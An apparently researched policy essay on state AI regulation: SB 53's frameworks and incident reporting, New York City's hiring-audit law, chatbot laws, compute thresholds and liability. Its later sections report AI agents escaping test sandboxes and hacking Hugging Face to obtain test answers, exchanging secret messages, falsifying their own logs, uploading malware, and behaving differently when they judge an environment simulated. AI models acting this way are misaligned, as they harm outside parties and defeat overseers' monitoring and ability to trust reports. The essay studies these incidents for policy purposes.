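Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, about two weeks before SB 53 took effect. The company presents the framework as a response to one of the law's key requirements, so it clearly exists because of the law. But Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. A company with two documents can make its more ambitious promises in the one that SB 53 doesn't oblige it to follow, although a false statement about either could still be unlawful.

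Companies would probably have published much of the content anyway. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's policy from before the law took effect, in which the company promised to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing a model. CSIS noted that the state laws are close to existing industry practice. This makes their effect hard to detect, because a developer that carried on as before would look much like one that had changed its behaviour to comply.

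SB 53 could make more difference when a company wants to abandon a promise. In July 2026, KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, had warned that many frontier developers were quietly retreating from their commitments. The law lets a large developer weaken its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and its reasons, so the public can at least see the change if the promise was in the framework.

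### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release (Fortune, 2026).

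OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report it released with the model, the company said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work alone for long periods.

SB 53 made this a dispute about a possible legal violation, punishable by a fine, rather than a voluntary promise. But OpenAI had written the rule it was accused of breaking, and a court would find an ambiguous rule harder to enforce. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before releasing the model. That seems right, since the law lets companies amend their frameworks openly.

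The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". It is not publicly known to have acted on the complaint. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November under older laws, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known.

### Why the Hugging Face hack fell outside the law

The July 2026 hack of Hugging Face was the first serious test of SB 53's incident reporting. OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's servers to find the test's answers. About 1,200 agents communicated through a message board they had found, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Yet Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's emergency office, told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

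*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. Three of the law's four categories of incident require types of actual harm that didn't occur, so only the fourth, deception by the model, could apply.

| What the law requires for a deception report | How the Hugging Face hack compares |
|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Uncertain in July; stronger after evidence that agents had faked logs |
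| This happened outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour | Arguably yes, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill |
| It showed a materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed, and the hardest condition to meet |

Stronger evidence of deception emerged after Snow spoke. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the hack qualified as a catastrophic risk, because it injured nobody and did little financial damage. But a model that can break out of a test and hack a real company has arguably shown the kind of capability the law is about. Officials need a report to judge the risk, but the developer must first judge the risk itself to know whether it has to report.

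A mandatory report might not have revealed much anyway. Arnold and Llerena note that the law requires little more than a date and a short summary. The useful details came from OpenAI and the investigators it chose to let in, who agreed not to examine how well the company had handled the incident. Bonta's investigators later learned of escapes that OpenAI had not made public, but through a consumer-protection inquiry.

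Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the hack. It might have, since its list of incidents was broader. But it also counted only incidents that had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection.

Nobody outside government can count the reports that California has received, because the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use and whistleblower complaints from the state's public-records law. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Some figures should appear from January 2027, when the emergency office must begin publishing anonymised annual summaries of incidents. The attorney general will do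 the same for whistleblower complaints, according to National Law Review.

Incident reports are kept confidential because a full report could teach attackers how to repeat the incident, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks of an internal model if nobody outside can verify its account. It argues that the incentive to do so is weak, because a false report leaves a written record that regulators can later use against the company. That deterrent works only if somebody eventually discovers the truth, as Bonta's investigators did through their own inquiry.

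California's government has accepted that the reporting rule is too narrow. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that include wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing. SB 53 has therefore helped inform later policy, partly because it failed to cover the year's most important incident.

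### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. It must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses such tools.

The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different races and sexes. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate divided by the men's, called the impact ratio, is 0.8. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

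The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. An employer that gives the score 45 per cent of the weight and the interview 40 per cent needs an audit, but it wouldn't if it reversed those weights. Employers choose the weights, and applicants have no way to see them. The law firm Fisher Phillips points out that employers can properly say they aren't covered if managers play the main part in the decision.

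*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) is the best-known study of the law. About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports (5 per cent) and 13 notices to applicants (3 per cent).

The other 95 per cent had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their managers had the final say. Some may have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where no one can tell from a missing document whether the company broke the rule. They therefore couldn't measure how many employers had failed to comply.

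Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits, because bad results would help people suing them for discrimination. Such a suit can cost far more than the maximum fine, which is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes an earlier count from the same project, quotes the researchers' suggestion that lawyers may advise clients that ignoring the law is less risky than publishing such evidence. If employers followed that advice, the published audits would show better results than are typical of the software. The published results do look good, with 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios in Wright's sample above 0.8, according to Gerchick and colleagues.

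Companies published more audits over time. Two months after the law took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found results from only five companies. By November 2024, after hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had collected 116 audits in 44 reports. These covered only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An industry survey had found that over 98 per cent of Fortune 500 companies used software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

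The audits were also less reassuring than they looked, because many applicants had not stated their race or sex. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio is 0.8. If another 50 applicants of unknown sex were all women and only 10 of them advanced, the total would be 50 of 150 women, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often conceal a ratio below 0.8. They also criticise auditors for using test data instead of records from real applicants.

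Enforcement did little to correct these problems. New York State's comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to its hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. That department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department had not consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

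SB 53 avoids one of the hiring law's weaknesses, because its coverage depends on computation and revenue, which are much harder to fudge than the weight a manager gives to a score. It also covers so few companies that a regulator can check them all. But its incident rule has the same weakness, because a developer that files no report may have had no incident or may have decided that what happened didn't count.

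### Chatbots: laws, lawsuits and publicity

Companies have changed their chatbots considerably for teenagers since 2025, but the best-known changes resulted at least as much from lawsuits and publicity as from state AI laws. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued the company and before Newsom signed SB 243. OpenAI may have been anticipating the bill, which was close to passing. Still, SB 243 doesn't require parental controls, so the lawsuit is the more likely cause.

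Character.AI went further, announcing in late October 2025 that it would stop minors from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. SB 243, which had become law that month, requires reminders and safeguards for minors but not a ban. The company was already facing lawsuits from bereaved families, and it mentioned news reports and questions from regulators in its announcement. Since the ban goes well beyond what SB 243 requires, the company was probably more worried about something other than the law.

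The clearest effect of a chatbot law came in Illinois. After the state banned AI therapy in August 2025, the start-up Slingshot AI blocked its therapy app, Ash, for users there and urged them to write to their legislators. People in Illinois could still discuss their depression with ChatGPT, which doesn't present itself as a therapist. Ash's withdrawal doesn't show whether users are safer, since that depends on whether apps designed for mental health give better help than general chatbots.

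| Change | What came shortly before it | How likely is it that a state AI law was the main cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compliance framework, December 2025 | SB 53's start date | Very likely |
| Ash blocked in Illinois, 2025 | The state's ban on AI therapy | Very likely |
| ChatGPT's parental controls, September 2025 | The Raine family's lawsuit | Unlikely |
| Character.AI's limits on minors, autumn 2025 | Lawsuits, press reports, regulators' questions and SB 243 | Possible, but other pressures were stronger |
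| OpenAI's new safety rules, 2026 | Its agents' break-outs | Unlikely |

The last row draws on The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of a months-long break-out by its agents.

Official data on SB 243 will come only after July 2027, when operators start reporting their crisis referrals. Researchers could test the law's effect sooner. They could open test accounts as 15-year-olds in California and in a state with no chatbot law, send the same messages for four hours, and record which accounts received a break reminder. A reminder only in California would be strong evidence that the law caused it. Reminders in both states could mean that the company applied California's rule nationwide or that it would have added them anyway, so the researchers would also need records from before the law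 took effect.

### What different state laws cost

Companies complain about the cost of differing state laws more than they document it. For frontier developers, the extra cost is probably small. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* argues that further reports on internal models should be fairly cheap once a company has a system for producing them, because it can reuse its test results and the summaries it already sends to states. This argument is not based on measured costs, and it applies only to companies that already do this work.

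In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose funders include large technology companies, published a much larger estimate for state privacy laws. It projected that they could cost out-of-state businesses between $98 billion and $112 billion a year if Congress didn't act. This projection covers businesses of every kind that handle personal data, so it is a poor guide to the cost of frontier laws that put their main duties on a handful of rich developers. It may be more relevant to rules on hiring software or chatbots, which apply to many smaller firms.

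A company can reduce compliance costs by following one state's rule everywhere. With safety frameworks this happens almost automatically, since anyone can read the document and the testing it describes benefits every user. OpenAI also offered its parental controls well beyond California. A company has more reason to leave a state when its product is specialised and the local market is small. Before Ash, Sony had declined to sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognises faces, in Illinois because of the state's biometric privacy law. The leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, still offer their models in California despite SB 53.

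Stricter rules could also cost some companies more than others. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face hack, it asked California to strengthen the law. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. The current law limits that risk by exempting smaller developers from its heavier duties. If California adds compulsory testing, the fixed cost will be largest, relative to revenue, for companies just above the revenue threshold.

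## Can rules on behaviour do the work of duties on models?

Rules on behaviour can mostly replace duties on models when an AI system harms people one at a time and somebody can see it happening. They can do much less about an unreleased model or about harm that no court could undo. Duties on models can cover those cases, but states have based them on the number of operations used in training, which is becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do.

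### The case for regulating what AI does

Harmful behaviour leaves evidence. An investigator who suspects that a chatbot encourages teenagers to hurt themselves can read its conversations or test it herself, without having to predict what the model might do next year.

A rule on behaviour can also outlast the technology that legislators had in mind, while a rule tied to one technology can be avoided by using another. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* gives the example of European law on genetically modified crops, which targets plants altered with one laboratory method, recombinant DNA. Seed companies instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, and produced crops with the traits they wanted outside the law. These crops may be no safer than the ones the law covers. A ban on fake nude images doesn't have this weakness, because it applies however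 the software made the image.

Such rules place little burden on most small developers. A start-up that makes software for translating menus will hardly be affected by a rule against encouraging self-harm, whereas a licensing rule for all AI models could stop it from opening. The same paper argues that the many uses of a general-purpose model have little in common except technical features such as the model's size, so rules on the model itself are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". That is a fair criticism of a model rule meant to prevent every kind of harm, but less so of the state frontier laws, which deal only with catastrophes.

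### How far rules on use can reach

Rules on use can burden far more businesses than a frontier law does. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite HB 1709, a Texas bill that resembled Colorado's 2024 law and was abandoned in 2025. It would have required risk-management plans and impact assessments from developers, distributors and business users. It defined employment decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. By contrast, they estimate that five to ten American companies are building frontier AI.

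The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Ball quotes in Hyperdimensional, goes further, arguing that regulating use naturally leads to universal surveillance because officials have to check what everyone does with AI. HB 1709 would have produced paperwork rather than surveillance, but the paperwork alone might have discouraged some firms from using AI.

Texas's HB 1709 would have applied wherever a business used AI in certain settings. A narrower rule, such as the duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, doesn't affect an employer that posts a job. The Texas example is therefore a good reason to write rules about specific behaviour instead of every use of AI in a sector, but it does little to justify regulating only frontier developers.

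### Harm that a later penalty can't repair

Making a biological weapon is already a crime, whatever tools the maker uses, but prosecuting somebody after an epidemic has started won't stop it. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* generally favours regulating uses but accepts technical rules if three conditions are met: a rule on uses and consequences is impractical for the risk in question; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the technical rule does more good than harm.

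Help with biological weapons arguably meets all of these conditions, although people still dispute how plausible the risk is. A companion chatbot that encourages self-harm does not meet the first, because states can require crisis protocols without regulating the underlying model.

A model can also be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. A spy could steal its weights, or the company could use it internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a tendency to deceive people would probably develop during training, and that users could rarely detect it. A rule requiring users to be careful would therefore do little to protect the people being deceived.

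Penalties after the event are weaker still for agents, AI systems that choose and carry out the steps towards a goal the user sets. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulation normally holds people responsible for risks they can foresee and control, and that an agent's user may be able to do neither. They would keep the user primarily responsible but also hold developers and intermediaries responsible for what they knew and could have prevented. Microsoft funded the research, but this conclusion doesn't obviously favour a company that supplies AI to others.

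### What a computation threshold misses

In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that SB 1047's computation threshold would almost certainly have excluded o1-mini, although the model could beat many frontier models at programming, a skill that matters for cyberattacks.

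Developers have several other ways to get more capability from less training. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a larger one. In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parts to an existing model and trains those. A developer can also let a finished model do more computation for each question, for example by generating many answers and keeping the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the savings in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), but they warn that the underlying experiments had other aims.

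| Method | Estimated saving in training computation | Does SB 53's count include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Usually little effect on general ability below about 15 per cent of the original training | Yes |
| Distillation | Up to about 10 times | Probably only the new model's own training |
| Model expansion | 20 to 76 per cent | Probably, but the total may stay below the threshold |
| More computation per answer | About 100 times, and more for mathematics and programming | No |

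Computation per answer is the largest gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold. By these estimates, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each answer could make the model perform like one trained with 10^26. An answer that normally costs one cent would then cost between $1 and $10. That is far too expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users, but a criminal who needs only a few good answers could easily afford it.

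A broader count would also create problems. Because SB 53 adds fine-tuning to the original training, a start-up that downloads an open model trained with 9.9×10^25 operations and adds 2×10^24 of its own may become a frontier developer after doing only about 2 per cent of the total computation. Pistillo and Villalobos would avoid this by counting fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise harder questions, such as whether to count both runs when training fails and has to restart, or whether to include the computation used to generate the training data. States that answered these questions differently could disagree about whether the same model was covered.

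Nobody has yet found a better technical measure for a statute to use. A law could apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability, but then a developer could avoid the law by not testing for that ability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that thresholds remain useful as a first screen and examines how regulators could add controls while a model is running. Commercial providers already had the basic technology for fifteen of the twenty methods in the study, but none of the twenty was adequate against a powerful government running the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards built into a model.

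### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text would apply the law to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a company's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one by one.

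An entity-based rule, which applies to a company rather than to a model, can cover dangers that no single model creates. For example, a company might hire a saboteur, lose a secret training method to a spy, or run hundreds of small models together, each below the computation threshold. The rule also makes it matter less whether an update counts as a "new" model, because the company can report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found.

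Companies could try to stay under the limit by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking and employment law, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. They worry more that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. A group that spent $20 million distilling a leading model would be outside their rule even if the result could help somebody make a weapon. They admit they have no very good answer beyond heavy investment in defences.

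SB 53 mixes the two approaches, because its full duties depend on a company's revenue as well as its models. But it requires release reports only for models above the computation threshold, so a large developer can release a capable small model without a report. California could close this gap by requiring a report for any model that performs as well as one of the company's earlier frontier models.

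### Four cases

| Case | Main rules that apply | When | To whom | Evidence a regulator would have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot encourages self-harm | Chatbot laws, consumer-protection law | Once the company offers the chatbot | The operator | Conversations, the crisis protocol, test accounts |
| A tool makes nude images of real people | Minnesota's HF 1606, on hold during an appeal | Once the service lets users make such images | The supplier | The images, victims' complaints, tests of the tool |
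| An agent enters an outside company's system during a developer's test | Consumer-protection and nuisance law; possibly the frontier laws' incident duty | Usually after the break-in | The developer | The victim's records, and the developer's logs if the state obtains them |
| An unreleased model could help make a biological weapon | Frontier laws' duties on frameworks and internal use | Before release | Large frontier developers | The published framework and the developer's own summary of the risk |

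Rules on behaviour suit the chatbot and the image tool. A frontier law would add almost nothing, because one suicide is far below its definition of a catastrophe and a model can make fake nude images with less training than the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. Minnesota's approach may not work when a schoolboy runs an openly available model on his own laptop, since there may be no service to penalise. The state would then have to rely on laws against making or sharing the image.

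Behaviour-based rules would not apply to the unreleased model, since it has not yet done anything. The frontier laws do apply, but the state receives a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use. Arnold and Llerena warn that this kind of reporting duty encourages companies to skip assessments, or do them badly, unless the law also sets minimum requirements for them. SB 53 lets the company choose the tests.

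### The break-ins of 2026

AI agents entered outside organisations' systems several times in 2026. In one case, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox during a test of hacking skill and attacked Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

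According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided to let the test continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September. Its Claude models were doing hacking exercises built by an outside firm. The instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the incident that most worried Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was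 real.

A law against intentional hacking is hard to apply to these cases, because neither company is known to have told a model to attack the victims. An attorney general can argue instead that the developer was careless or misled the public. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect people.

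A state's power to demand records matters because a company can limit what invited investigators see. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, while Mission Local says the period began on 26 June. Both periods exclude the warning signs in May, but California could request records of them in its September subpoena.

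### Why behaviour in tests may not predict behaviour in use

Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal misbehaviour this serious. It explains that it had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. Testers can try only the situations they think of, and accidents and users will produce others.

A model may also behave differently because its surroundings look like a test. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The experiment doesn't show whether they would be more careful on the real internet or would mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 apparently did.

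Models can behave worse in tests than in ordinary use, partly because developers often remove safeguards to measure what a model can do. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. The reverse can also happen, because a business can fine-tune a model or give it new instructions, and its behaviour may then differ greatly from what the original developer tested.

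Reading a model's reasoning helps, but the reasoning can be misleading. Anthropic tested a monitor that relied on written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the situation as having no real stakes. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

### How to combine the approaches

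Since tests miss so much, a frontier law should also respond to what models do. Incident reporting is the easiest place to start. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of loss of control or deception, as well as other events such as unexpected abilities and security failures. They would let a company send a short notice while it deals with an emergency and give the details later.

If SB 53 had required a report whenever a model entered a computer system without the owner's permission, the break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic would have been reportable without anyone first estimating the risk of a catastrophe. The Next Web reports that OpenAI made a similar proposal in August, covering conduct that could bypass an outside party's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording might not cover an agent that merely reaches the internet without permission, which OpenAI's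 staff saw in the spring. A rule that also covered this could have led to a report in June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

Reporting rules also depend on developers looking for incidents. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August. A 15-day deadline that runs from discovery would have started about seven months after the incident, so the law also needs to require developers to monitor tests.

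Auditors can compare a company's behaviour with its published framework, as they will in Illinois from 2028. These audits will be more useful if the framework contains specific promises. For example, OpenAI says it introduced a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider internal use of its Astra model, to check whether the model acts as its developers intend. If a framework promised such an evaluation, an auditor could check when it took place and what the company did about the results.

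An auditor looking for break-ins needs access to far more than a sample of transcripts. Anthropic found its first three incidents, which involved six test runs, by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Someone who read 1,000 of those at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of the six. The auditor would have to search all the transcripts with software and then check the search, because Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

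Liability can encourage precaution if a careless developer has to pay and a careful one has a defence. Texas's intent test protects careless and careful developers alike. A better law would hold developers liable for negligence and treat a sound framework, an independent audit and prompt reporting as evidence of care. The defence shouldn't be automatic, or a company could write a weak framework, pass its audit and owe its victims nothing.

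Courts would also have to divide responsibility between companies. In Anthropic's incidents, an outside firm built the faulty exercises, but Anthropic ran its models in them without the usual safeguards. Under the approach that Reed and colleagues recommend, courts would consider what each firm knew and could have prevented. But liability is a poor substitute for precautions against a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed the two firms' combined assets.

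### What states can do alone and where they need help

States can already require incident reports to cover more, require audits that examine logs, and set rules on negligence, all without secret information. A state official can understand that a model broke into a company and can hire outside experts to find out how.

States would find it harder to judge whether a model gives dangerous help with biological weapons. An evaluator has to know which steps are the real obstacles to making a weapon, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. A state can require a developer to run a test, but would struggle to design a good one or interpret the result. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead on such risks because states often lack resources, expertise and political legitimacy.

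OpenAI has asked Congress for a national version of the combined approach. Its requests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, include common testing protocols, compulsory alignment evaluations before release, and prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. Common protocols would also help states, because their auditors could use tests designed by national experts.

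State legislatures can make federal help easier to get by letting officials share companies' reports confidentially with CAISI, the federal testing body. Some state laws restrict officials from sharing what companies report about internal use, which may be the information national-security experts most need. A state would find it harder to get information from Europe by itself. The EU's AI Act allows officials to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, and California would probably have to rely on the federal government to sign one.
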